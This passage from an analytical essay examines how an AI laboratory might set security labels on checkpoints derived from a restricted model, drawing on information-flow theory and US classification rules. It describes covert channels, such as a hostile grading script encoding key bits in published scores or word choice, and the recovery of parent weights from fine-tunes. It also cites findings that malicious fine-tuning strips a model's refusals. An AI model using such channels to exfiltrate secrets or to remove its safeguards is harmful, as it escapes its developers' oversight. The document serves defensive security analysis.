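Counting can also make a release look worse than it is. A hash function turns a password into a number from which the password is hard to recover. If no two passwords have the same hash, then in theory the hash determines the password, so releasing the hash also releases the password, even if nobody could do the calculation. Sabelfeld and Sands show that this is a problem for delimited release, a definition under which a program may reveal only what follows from a list of approved expressions. If the list includes the hash, the definition accepts a program that publishes the hash and then the password itself.

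For derived checkpoints, the limit is usually too high to be useful. The distilled student's 20 GB file could hold up to 160 billion bits about P. That is one percent of the size of P's checkpoint, but it is enough to encode almost any skill a laboratory might worry about.

### Who owns the right to release

In older systems, the power to declassify belonged to programs acting for an authority that everyone had to trust. Myers and Liskov divide this power among the owners of the data. In their decentralized label model, a label is a list of policies, and each policy names an owner and the readers that owner allows. Anything computed from two inputs carries the policies of both, and a person may read it only if every policy allows them to.

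Suppose P belongs to the laboratory's security team, which allows engineers to read it, and a set of support transcripts belongs to the privacy team, which allows support staff to read them. A version of P fine-tuned on the transcripts has the label

{security: engineers; privacy: support staff}.

Only someone who is both an engineer and a member of the support staff may read it. The security team can release a copy with its own policy relaxed or removed, but it can't change the privacy team's policy. Formally, a program may relabel data from L₁ to L₂ if

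L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A,

where ⊑ means "is no stricter than" and L_A contains, for each owner the program acts for, a policy that allows no readers at all. Such a policy is as strict as possible, so the program can drop any policy that belongs to those owners. L₂ must still enforce everyone else's.

Myers and Liskov illustrate this with Bob, who prepares his taxes using a program called WebTax. It combines Bob's private figures with a secret database belonging to a firm called Preparer. The half-finished tax form carries both owners' policies, so neither Bob nor Preparer can read it. At the end, WebTax uses Preparer's authority to remove Preparer's policy, so Bob can read his form. He still can't read the database, and WebTax can't send his figures to anyone else.

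The finished form reveals a little about the database, and Bob could learn more by submitting many sets of figures. Myers and Liskov suggest that this isn't a practical problem if Preparer charges more for each form than the leaked information is worth. A company that sells access to a model is in a similar position, but setting such a price is harder because a customer can combine a million replies.

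### When an attacker chooses what to release

The right owner can approve a release and still have no control over its contents. Suppose that every week the laboratory's release program reads a number from a results file, checks that it lies between 0 and 1,000, and posts it on a public page. The program has no bugs, and the head of evaluations has approved the weekly posts. The results file comes from a grading script that an engineer downloaded from a public site. The script runs at critical because it has to read P's answers. It can also read an encryption key stored on the same machine, but it can't write to the public page directly.

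A hostile script could ignore P's answers and write a number from 0 to 511 that encodes the first nine bits of the key. The next week it would send the next nine. The release program would post every number, since each looks like a plausible score, and after 29 weeks the attacker would have the whole 256-bit key.

Robust declassification forbids this design. Under this condition, an attacker who can change the untrusted parts of a system must learn no more than one who merely watches. Write c[a] for a program whose untrusted parts contain the code a. Leaving aside programs that never finish, Myers and colleagues require that for any two memories and any two pieces of attacker code a and a′,

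view(c[a], M₁) = view(c[a], M₂) implies view(c[a′], M₁) = view(c[a′], M₂).

Let M₁ and M₂ contain the same model P but different keys, let a be an honest grading script, and let a′ be the hostile one. The public page shows the same scores for M₁ and M₂ under a but different numbers under a′, so the system isn't robust.

Myers and colleagues also show how a compiler can check for robustness before a program runs. Each piece of data gets an integrity label, which records whether an attacker could have influenced it. The program may declassify only data that no attacker could have influenced, and only where no attacker could have affected the decision to release it. The results file breaks the first requirement because the downloaded script wrote it. If outsiders could trigger a post whenever they liked, the release program would break the second. Myers and colleagues prove that every program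 that passes the check is robust.

#### Questions chosen to send a message

The laboratory could replace the downloaded grading script with one of its own and keep using an outside script to pick the test questions. The check would still reject the design, because untrusted questions influence the score.

That is often too strict. Myers and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells secret information and lets each customer choose which of two items to buy. The customer is untrusted and controls what the shop releases, but this is acceptable as long as the customer pays. They therefore add endorsement, an operation that marks untrusted data as trusted. This gives a weaker condition, which they call qualified robustness, under which the attacker may influence a release through endorsed data. If the laboratory endorses the list of questions, the release meets this condition.

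Endorsement makes the attack possible again. Suppose the outside script also runs at critical and can see which questions P answers correctly. To send the number 300, it picks 300 questions that P gets right and 700 that P gets wrong. The script then determines the published score even though the grading is accurate.

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, close this gap with a condition called transparent endorsement. A system may endorse data only if the people who supplied it could have read it. The script's author is an outsider with no access to critical files, but the script runs inside the laboratory and writes a list of questions labelled critical. The list could depend on secrets the author has never seen, so the laboratory may not endorse it. If the author had sent a public list before P was tested, the laboratory could endorse it, because the author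 couldn't have hidden a secret in the list without having had access to that secret.

Cecchetti and colleagues also describe a sealed-bid auction. Alice gives her bid to an auctioneer, who passes a sealed copy to Bob. Bob can't read it, but his program can add one to the hidden number and submit the result as his own sealed bid, so he wins by the smallest possible margin. Robust declassification alone doesn't prevent this, since the auctioneer endorses both bids before opening them. Transparent endorsement does, because Bob's bid contains information he couldn't read.

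Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that, in their programming language, data that is both secret and untrusted can never affect anything outside that category, so no reviewer can release it, even if it looks harmless.

This would mean that a laboratory could never lower the label of a derived checkpoint if the training job ran downloaded code with access to P, because the resulting file would be both secret and untrusted. Web pages in the training data are less of a problem, because the people who wrote them had no access to P and the laboratory can endorse the pages before training begins. A laboratory that wants to share its derived models would therefore need to control its training code from the start. Few laboratories could do this fully, because real training systems contain millions of lines of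 other people's code. The proof covers a small experimental language rather than systems of this kind.

A chat service can satisfy both conditions and still let a customer send a million prompts and keep all the replies. Customers write the prompts, which determine what P reveals, and the laboratory can endorse those prompts because customers can read what they typed. The conditions restrict only who can influence a release, so the laboratory needs a separate limit on how much it releases.

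### People and programs as downgraders

In the Bell-LaPadula model, the downgrader is a trusted subject, a program exempt from the rule against writing data to a lower level. The model has no rule about what a trusted subject should write, so security depends on the program being correct, and it helps to keep the program small. Myers and Liskov recommend that only the part of WebTax that releases the finished form should hold Preparer's authority. The laboratory could likewise exempt a 50-line release program, which an engineer can check in an afternoon, instead of its whole evaluation system.

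A human reviewer can recognise things a program would miss, such as a harmless-looking chart that gives away a launch date. But reviewers tend to judge a file by what they see on the screen. In 2005 the US-led military command in Iraq published a report on the killing of Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer, with the classified passages blacked out. The blacked-out text was still in the file, and readers recovered it by copying and pasting.

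Wording can also hide information. If a program can choose between "big" and "large" once in each answer, it can send one bit per answer. A thousand answers could hold three 256-bit encryption keys. Reading more carefully wouldn't help, because both words are correct.

Many organisations require two people to approve a sensitive release. In a system with owner labels, data that belongs to two owners already needs the consent of both. If each reviewer misses one problem in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two-person approval also protects against a single dishonest or hurried reviewer. It does little against hidden content, since two people looking at the same screen will both miss it.

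Automated release rules are better at limiting how much could be hidden in a release. A program can check every release in the same way and keep a running total of the bits released. It can also reduce the room for hidden messages, for example by rounding P's score to the nearest ten, which leaves 101 possible values and lowers the limit from 10 bits to 6.7. But it can't recognise that an accurate, correctly formatted number is sensitive. Because people and programs have different weaknesses, it makes sense for staff to decide which kinds of release to allow and for a small program to carry them out. Approval rules at AI companies also tend to combine automated tests with a decision by senior staff.

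### Original and derivative classification in the United States

The United States government has long experience with human downgraders. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* that presidents usually set the rules by executive order, including who may classify information and how it is declassified. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), available on the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) website, has separate parts for original classification, derivative classification, and declassification and downgrading.

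In original classification, an official decides for the first time that information needs protection. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* lists four conditions. The official must have the authority to classify, the government must own or control the information, the information must belong to one of the listed categories, and the official must determine that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, the official should leave it unclassified.

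Derivative classification works like a join, carrying markings over from classified sources. The Department of Justice's rule, *Derivative classification*, lets people do this without original classification authority, but they must respect the original decisions and copy the "pertinent" markings. An analyst who summarises a secret report can therefore mark the summary secret, but can't decide that it should be unclassified.

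The order reserves declassification for the official who made the original classification decision, that official's successor or supervisor, and others with written authority to declassify. An analyst who thinks a marking is wrong may challenge it, but must follow it in the meantime. If someone declassifies information without proper authority, it remains classified under *32 C.F.R. Part 2001*, and officials must restore the markings. Restoring them may be enough for a memo that has only circulated inside an agency, but would do little about a checkpoint that thousands of people had downloaded.

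The order appears to be still in force as of October 2026. ISOO still bases its derivative classification rule on section 2.1 of the order. President Trump signed a memorandum on national security systems in June 2026, but it concerns the cybersecurity of systems that handle classified information, according to *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* (Hernandez, 2026). Some agency rules are out of date. The Department of Justice's regulation, *28 C.F.R. § 17.26*, still cited the previous order, Executive Order 12958, in October 2024, though it imposes the same duty to carry markings forward.

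An engineer who fine-tunes P would be the counterpart of a derivative classifier. She would give the new checkpoint P's label without special authority, but would have to ask someone else to lower it. The American system uses both rules proposed for checkpoints. Original classifiers judge the harm that disclosure could cause, much as the capability rule requires. Derivative classifiers copy the source's label, as the provenance rule requires. That label stays until someone with authority reconsiders the harm.

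#### Where the comparison with weights fails

American classified documents normally carry a separate marking on each paragraph, which is why the word "pertinent" matters in the rule on derivative classification. An author who uses only an unclassified paragraph from a secret report doesn't have to mark the new document secret. A checkpoint has no such paragraphs, so unless the laboratory trained separate modules, an engineer who builds on P can't easily take only the harmless part.

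An official who declassifies a document can read it and get a fair idea of what a stranger would learn from it. A reviewer who read P's trillion weights would learn almost nothing about what P can do, and so has to run the model and test it. But a model's output depends on what its user asks, so a reviewer could approve a checkpoint without ever seeing the skill that should have kept its label high.

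## What the label on a checkpoint protects

Before lowering a checkpoint's label, a reviewer has to know what harm the laboratory wants the label to prevent. A "Critical" label on the parent model P could be meant to prevent at least six different harms. A derived checkpoint may pose only some of them, and the provenance and capability rules cover different sets of them.

### Six harms

Someone could use P to do damage, for example by breaking into computer networks. Customers who use P over the internet must get past filters and monitoring, and the laboratory can close their accounts. A thief who has the weights faces none of these controls. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two other things such a thief needs: the computing power to run the model, which it put at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words, and the architecture,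 which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Safety training offers little protection, because a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove it, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

A thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND argues that weights deserve special protection because they combine everything that is hard to obtain: computing power, data and improved algorithms. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Even the theft of a model that isn't dangerous can hurt its developer, since a rival could make money from a stolen translation system, for example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also gives both misuse and intellectual property as reasons to secure weights. It adds that, in principle, protection should cover every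 stage of a model's training, as well as auxiliary classifiers.

Derived checkpoints can also reveal their parent's weights. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered the original weights of a Mistral language model with high precision from a small number of fine-tuned versions, each with its adapter merged in. This undid the safety training. A laboratory that shared several harmless specialised versions of a model in this form could expose the original weights.

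The next worry is the leaking of private training data. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) warns that a model can memorise such data and reveal it once someone deploys or shares the model. This harms the people in the data, such as the customers in a set of support transcripts, whatever the model's abilities.

Secret training methods are a separate asset from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the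 thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. A rival that learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have made all its later models more useful.

Many methods can leak in a conversation, so a label on a checkpoint can't be their main protection. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Two experiments suggest how much a model can disclose about its training data, which is often part of the secret recipe:

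- Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open models readily reproduce examples from the later stages of their training, often with small changes, such as different numbers in the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. A base model trained on the extracted examples recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance.
- Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to pick useful training documents from the public web. A news classifier trained on their selection was 80 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for random documents and an expert benchmark of 88 percent.

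An attacker could practise on a child checkpoint and then attack its deployed parent. With the child's file, the attacker could try millions of prompts without the laboratory seeing the failures. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists targeted attacks among the possible results of stolen or altered weights. There is less evidence on how well attacks carry over from child to parent. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) studied a Llama model and a version fine-tuned for security work. The child inherited internal circuits from its parent, so the two could share some weaknesses. But fine-tuning also introduced new ones, such as errors when someone rewrote a PowerShell command without changing what it did. In those cases, practising on the child would be a poor guide to attacking the parent.

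### The case for the provenance rule

The argument for giving a child the join of its inputs' labels has four premises:

1. The child's weights depend on the parent's weights or outputs.
2. If one thing depends on another, information may have passed between them.
3. For a file as large as a checkpoint, nobody can yet show reliably what passed.
4. A file that may hold critical information should stay critical until someone with authority finds otherwise.

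The first premise is true by definition, and the second is Denning's account of information flow. The third depends on the state of research and could become false for some kinds of derivative. The fourth is a judgement about which mistake is worse. If the laboratory labels a harmless file critical, it loses some work and can correct the label later, but it can't recall a dangerous file that strangers have downloaded.

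A theorem that Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues cite in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* partly supports the rule. If one output is just a processed version of another, it never leaks more about the secret than the original does, whatever the adversary already knows or wants. A 4-bit copy is P after rounding, so it can't reveal more about P than P does. The parent's label is therefore high enough for harms that consist of revealing P.

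The obvious objection is that dependence says nothing about amount, so the rule gives P's benchmark score the same label as the 4-bit copy.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it only decides who has to produce evidence. Both files start at critical. The score's ten-bit limit is enough evidence to lower its label within minutes, while the distilled student's limit of 160 billion bits rules out very little. I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the rule a starting point for deciding the label.

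The rule can also set a label too low. When the laboratory fine-tunes a restricted model on public chemistry papers, the join is restricted, even if the new model can do things that the laboratory would call critical. For example, the laboratory made P from public text, internal documents and a training recipe labelled restricted, so the join of its inputs is restricted. Someone labelled P critical after judging what it could do. Each family tree needs such a judgement at its root, just as derivative classification needs an original classifier.

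### The case for the capability rule

The argument for labelling a checkpoint by what it can do is shorter:

1. The laboratory restricts P because of what people could do with it.
2. What people can do with a checkpoint depends on the numbers in the file and not on where they came from.
3. Tests can show what people could do with it.

The second premise is intuitively compelling. If two engineers produced identical files, one from P and one from public data, the provenance rule would give the same numbers different labels. A defender of that rule could answer that an attacker who knows the numbers came from P learns something about P. But this matters only for harms that involve P's secrets, so it is irrelevant to a criminal who just wants to run the model.

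The third premise is weaker, since a test that fails to elicit a capability may only show that the testers asked in the wrong way. Results for a parent model also may not hold for its derivatives. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a model that passed its safety evaluation can have derivatives that would have failed. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) recommends repeating safety tests after quantization for similar reasons. Under the capability rule, each of a laboratory's hundreds of derived files therefore needs its own tests.

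The best reply is that testers can fine-tune the child on the dangerous task and give it good tools, as an attacker would, then label it by the result. The provenance rule has the same problem, because P's own label came from tests. If the testers missed a skill in P, every descendant may inherit a label that is too low.

Tools also improve after the tests are over, and better tools raised the scores of two models on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to their weights. This benchmark measures how well AI agents learn to act in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public tasks with the official harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It scored 38.3 percent with two settings changed so that it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra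 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests.

A laboratory can respond by adding a safety margin and repeating the tests when tools improve. Repeating the tests works well for files that stay inside the laboratory. Once a file has been shared with outsiders, the margin has to cover every tool invented while the file is still useful, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

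The first premise leaves out most of the six harms. A child could show no dangerous skill on any test and still reveal customer data or P's weights. Defenders of the capability rule can widen "what people could do with it" to include recovering those secrets, but the answer then depends on what else the adversary has. Horwitz and colleagues needed several fine-tuned models together for their recovery, so testers who examined one at a time could have approved each of them. This seems to me the most serious objection to the capability rule, because better tests of a single file would not remove it.

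### A savings rule

Neither rule accounts for what an adversary could get without the file. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A third rule, the savings rule, generalises this point by basing the label on how much a file saves a capable adversary compared with starting from the best public model. A European exemption for models weaker than public ones rests on a similar idea.

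This rule has a counterpart in the theory of information leaks. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (2012), an earlier paper by Alvim and colleagues, measures a leak by how much the adversary benefits. Let V be the most an adversary can expect to gain by choosing the best available action. The value of a file is then

saving = V(with the file and everything public) − V(with everything public).

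Alvim and colleagues use "additive leakage" to mean the difference between an adversary's position before and after a leak. In their example, 1,000 users each have a random 10-bit password, and a faulty system reveals one user's password, leaking ten bits. If the attacker needs all the passwords, the chance of guessing them rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, still practically zero. If any one account is enough, the chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. They note that the gain can also be measured in money, so the attacker can compare it with the cost of the attack.

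Suppose the laboratory labels a file critical if it saves an adversary more than $100 million, and public if it saves less than $10 million. Matching P's most dangerous skill would cost $400 million starting from the best public model, $2 million starting from the 4-bit copy, and $395 million starting from the distilled student. The 4-bit copy therefore saves $398 million and is critical, while the student saves $5 million and can be public.

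These labels would change even if nobody touched the files. If the computing power needed to match P keeps halving every eight months, and the price of computing stays the same, the $400 million would fall to $50 million in two years. The 4-bit copy couldn't save more than that, so it would no longer be critical. This is an advantage over the provenance rule, which can't account for a secret's age.

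The weak point is the cost estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, not counting earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The estimated saving from a stolen copy could differ by a factor of about ninety, depending on which figure a reviewer used. A laboratory can partly address this by using broad cost bands and taking the higher estimate when in doubt. It then doesn't matter whether the figure is $5 million or $8 million, though a gap as large as $5 million to $500 million still matters.

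The rule also depends on which adversary the laboratory has in mind. A government might gain little by stealing P because it could train a similar model, while a criminal group that could not afford to train one would gain an ability it could not get any other way. The laboratory should therefore compare several kinds of adversary and use the largest gain.

Small releases could also add up. If the laboratory publishes a model that saves an adversary $9 million, that model becomes part of the public baseline, and next year's release only needs to stay within $10 million of that baseline. After ten such releases, the adversary has saved $90 million, though no single release broke the rule. To prevent this, the laboratory could keep a running total across its releases, as a release program does with leaked bits.

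### Four difficult files

For each of the following files, at least two of the rules give different labels. As before, P is critical, its training recipe is restricted, and all the labels are invented.

| File | Provenance rule | Capability rule | Savings rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twin of P, retrained from the same recipe | restricted | critical | critical |
| P with heavy noise added to its weights | critical | public | unclear |
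| P's tokenizer | restricted | public | public or internal |
| A student that is dangerous but weaker than a public model | critical | restricted | public |

#### The twin

Suppose the laboratory loses P and trains a new model with the same recipe and data but different random starting weights. The new model has P's abilities but different final weights. Because P wasn't one of its inputs, the provenance rule gives it only the recipe's label. That label is clearly too low, so someone has to classify the new model from scratch.

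The twin may even reveal something about P, since both came from the same recipe. Alvim and colleagues analyse leaks of this kind, in which an adversary infers a secret from an apparently unrelated output by knowing how the two are connected. They prove that such a leak can't exceed the capacity of the channel that produced the output, but for a 2 TB twin that limit is too high to give much reassurance.

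#### The noisy copy

Now suppose an engineer adds random noise to every weight in P until the model produces only gibberish. The capability rule makes the file public, while the provenance rule keeps it critical. Which of them is right depends on the amount of noise. By a standard formula for noisy channels, a noisy weight carries at most

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

about the original, where S and N are the variances of the weights and the noise. If the noise is typically ten times as large as the weights, S/N is 1/100 and the limit is about 0.0072 bits per weight. That seems negligible, but P has a trillion weights, so the file could hold 7 billion bits about P. If the noise is a million times as large as the weights, the limit for the whole file is about 0.7 bits, less than the benchmark score reveals. The provenance rule is then absurdly strict.

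The table lists the first case as "unclear" because nobody knows whether an adversary could use 7 billion bits spread so thinly. A model that no longer works can still be traceable. *modelDNA* (2026), a tool that infers a model's ancestry from samples of its weights, identifies the parent of even heavily quantized copies, although rounding noise can hide whether the file is a plain copy or a light fine-tune. Several noisy copies also reveal more about the weights than one does. If the laboratory released 10,000 copies with independent noise in each, averaging them would shrink the noise from ten times the size of the weights to a tenth of their size.

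#### The tokenizer

A tokenizer is a small file that splits text into tokens, the pieces a language model reads. A common method starts with single characters or bytes, repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text, and adds each merged piece to the vocabulary. The laboratory makes the tokenizer before it trains P, so the tokenizer contains nothing from P's weights and can't do anything dangerous.

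A tokenizer can still reveal the data it was trained on. In a simplified model from *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026), a string becomes a token only if it occurs often enough in that data. Say the threshold is 1,000 occurrences, and a rare product name appears 400 times on the public web and 700 times in one company's documents. If the name is a token, the laboratory probably trained the tokenizer on those documents. Common words don't reveal this, because they would be tokens anyway. Jain and colleagues found that the defences they tested did not fully prevent leaks at the vocabulary sizes of real products.

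Many tokenizers also store the order of the merges. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this list to estimate how much of each kind of text the training data contains, which a laboratory may regard as part of its recipe. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that the list holds strictly more information than the vocabulary and that a language model can do without it. The laboratory could therefore better protect its recipe by publishing only the vocabulary. This would do little to protect the company whose documents it used, because Jain and colleagues trace the evidence of membership to rare tokens rather than to merge order.

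#### The weak student

The rules disagree most about a student model that could give some help with a dangerous task, but less help than a model anyone can download. It is critical under the rule based on ancestry and restricted under the rule based on skill. Under the savings rule it is public, because withholding it wouldn't stop anyone from doing the task.

The savings rule gives the most sensible answer for misuse. But a public model from another company doesn't contain traces of P's training data. Barbero and colleagues point out that because models reproduce their training data, distillation can amount to indirectly training on the teacher's original dataset. The student could therefore be useless to a criminal but valuable to a competitor, so it has to be compared with public models separately for each harm.

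### A label with several parts

The laboratory could replace its single level with one level for each of the six harms. The join would then take the higher level for each harm separately, and each harm's level could follow the rule that suits it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already separate two parts, with five security levels for weights and five for insights. In their example, an organisation might choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. The two scales aren't fully independent because weights can reveal methods, so protecting an insight also requires suitable protection for the models that embody it.

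Six parts with four levels each would give 4⁶ = 4,096 possible labels. If reviewers set each part wrongly 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, about 26 percent of labels would contain at least one mistake. Staff would also have more trouble working together. At the highest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That restriction is especially hard to work under in AI research, where researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong measures are costly but disagreed about whether the security was worth it.

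A label with three parts would keep most of the benefit with 64 possible labels. The first part could cover use, meaning misuse and the cost saved, and staff would set it by testing the file and comparing it with public models. The second could cover P's secrets, meaning its weights, training methods and weaknesses, and checkpoints derived from P would inherit it by default. The third could cover private data, and the data's owners would decide when to lower it. P might then have the label (critical, critical, internal).

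The weak student would start at (public, critical, internal), and staff would still need critical clearance to open it, because safeguards for a single file have to match its highest part. But the student's 160 billion bits are too few to hold even a 4-bit copy of P, which takes up 4 trillion bits, so the reviewer only has to consider P's methods and weaknesses. If the laboratory considers those restricted, the reviewer can lower the label to (public, restricted, internal), and many more of the staff can use the student.

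The parts would also age differently. The level for use should fall as public models improve, but those improvements don't make a customer's medical history less private. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some methods to lose their advantage within weeks and others to keep it for years.

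## Fine-tuned models, adapters and merged models

The weak student can move to a lower label partly because its file is too small to hold P's weights. That reasoning doesn't apply to the laboratory's chat fine-tune, which has as many weights as P and began as an exact copy of it. How much of P remains in the fine-tune depends on how much training changed those weights.

### How much of the parent a fine-tune keeps

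Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from those of three models fine-tuned from it. The differences were small and centred on zero. Three models from the Mistral 7B family, which have almost the same architecture but were not derived from Llama, differed from it far more.

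As a rough estimate, suppose P's weights have a typical size of 0.02, and fine-tuning changes them by a typical 0.001 (both figures are invented) and acts as random noise that partly hides the original. S/N is then 400. If the weights and the changes both follow bell curves, the noisy-channel formula used earlier for the noisy copy gives about 4.3 bits of information about the original in each fine-tuned weight, slightly more than in a 4-bit copy.

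Researchers have also compressed the weight difference to see how much of it a fine-tuned model needs. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept one bit for each weight, which records whether fine-tuning moved it up or down. For each matrix of weights they also stored one number, α, the average size of the changes:

compressed difference = α × sign(W_fine − W_base)

For example, if three weights change by +0.001, −0.003 and +0.002, α is 0.002 and the stored changes are +0.002, −0.002 and +0.002. Liu and colleagues then adjusted each α slightly so that the compressed model's outputs matched the fine-tuned model's.

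The one-bit difference worked well on 17 models with up to 70 billion weights, although it was less than a tenth of the size of the original difference. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama 2 7B scored 13.6 percent before its chat training, 22.7 percent afterwards, and 20.2 percent with the one-bit difference. Liu and colleagues also tried storing the difference as a rank-16 product of two thin matrices, as an adapter does, and the score fell to 5.1 percent. Full fine-tuning evidently spreads its changes over many more than 16 directions.

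BitDelta's early result doesn't hold for models that have had much more fine-tuning. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million math examples, and the average change in a weight grew from about 0.0005 to 0.0021. Compressing the weight differences to one bit lowered the performance of a set of heavily trained models by 56 percent on average. Li and colleagues' method adds a low-rank correction for the remaining error, and it lowered performance by only 6 percent with a difference one-eighth of the original size.

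Even these larger changes wouldn't hide the parent. If fine-tuning changed P's weights by a typical 0.0024, the average in Li and colleagues' test models, then by the same calculation each fine-tuned weight would still contain roughly 3 bits of information about the original weight.

How many weights change also depends on the type of training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries answers and training reinforces those that score well. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and related methods that learn from preferences. This training left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights effectively unchanged, including 86 percent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, left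 only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The study counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so some of the "unchanged" weights did move slightly.

Storing the exact difference between a fine-tuned model and its base takes far more space than storing an approximation that works. *ULPack* (2026) losslessly compressed the difference between GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version to 66 percent of the size of the weights it covered. Many of the small changes that take up this space apparently have little effect on what the model does.

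The chat fine-tune should inherit P's level for secrets, because a thief who took it would get nearly all of P's weights and avoid nearly all the cost of training P.

### How fine-tuning can raise a label

A child can also need a higher label than its parent. The join covers any private data that fine-tuning adds, but it does not cover new skills, as the earlier example of the chemistry papers showed. The size of the weight change does not reliably indicate whether the child has gained such skills.

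In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, that adjust a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights. They report that its GSM8K score rose from 76 to 91 percent. However, their main results table, which takes its starting scores from another paper, puts the model at 88 percent before training, so the gain on that test may be much smaller. The average over six math tests also rose, from 40 to 50 percent, compared with 55 percent after training every weight. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

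Thirteen numbers can't hold much mathematics, so the model probably already had most of the skill, and training made it use that skill more reliably. If so, a thief with the original model could do the same training cheaply, and the original's level for use should already account for this. Fine-tuning is a stronger reason to raise the level when it adds something expensive, such as rare data or months of training in a private simulator.

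Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an ordinary model complied with up to 67.5 percent of harmful requests after malicious training, and that the paper's defence reduced this only to 61 percent. An engineer who removes P's refusals makes misuse easier for colleagues who chat with the model, but makes little difference to a thief with the weights, who could have removed the refusals too. A reviewer therefore shouldn't lower a checkpoint's label because the model refuses dangerous requests.

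Training on a narrow topic can also change a model's behavior on unrelated topics. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied adapters trained on bad medical or financial advice. Models with these adapters also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Testing a model only on the subject of its training data would miss this.

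### Adapters on their own

Adapters are small compared with the matrices they change. At rank 16, an adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, which is 1/256 of the about 67 million in the full matrix.

The laboratory's adapter for P holds 80 billion bits, half as many as the weak student, so it is also too small to contain P in any usable form. It can't answer questions by itself. It is therefore a much better candidate for a lower label than the merged model from the same training run, which contains all of P plus a small change.

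An adapter does carry information about its training data. *W2T* (2026) finds that adapter weights encode attributes of the training data and how well the adapter will perform. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) uses the weights to recover the size of the training set for image generators. (LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual type of adapter.)

The subject of the training data is harder to infer from the weights. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 datasets from five fields, such as medicine and computer code. A classifier then predicted the field of a dataset it hadn't seen. Using summary statistics of the adapter's weights, it was right 42 percent of the time. Chance accuracy was 20 percent, which fell within the margin of error because there were so few datasets. When Rane ran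 the adapted model, the classifier was right 61 percent of the time using the model's internal activations and 64 percent using the text it generated.

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tried to recover whole documents that had been turned into adapters. Each document was a set of instructions for a task, such as reviewing code. They could identify the right document among 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters from the weights, without running the model. Reconstructing the document's text was much harder. Their best weight-based method recovered 22 percent of the key instructions. Running the adapter on its base model, with a small extra adapter trained to write out the document, recovered 39 to 44 percent. This fell below 2 percent with the wrong adapter attached, so the recovered instructions came from the adapter.

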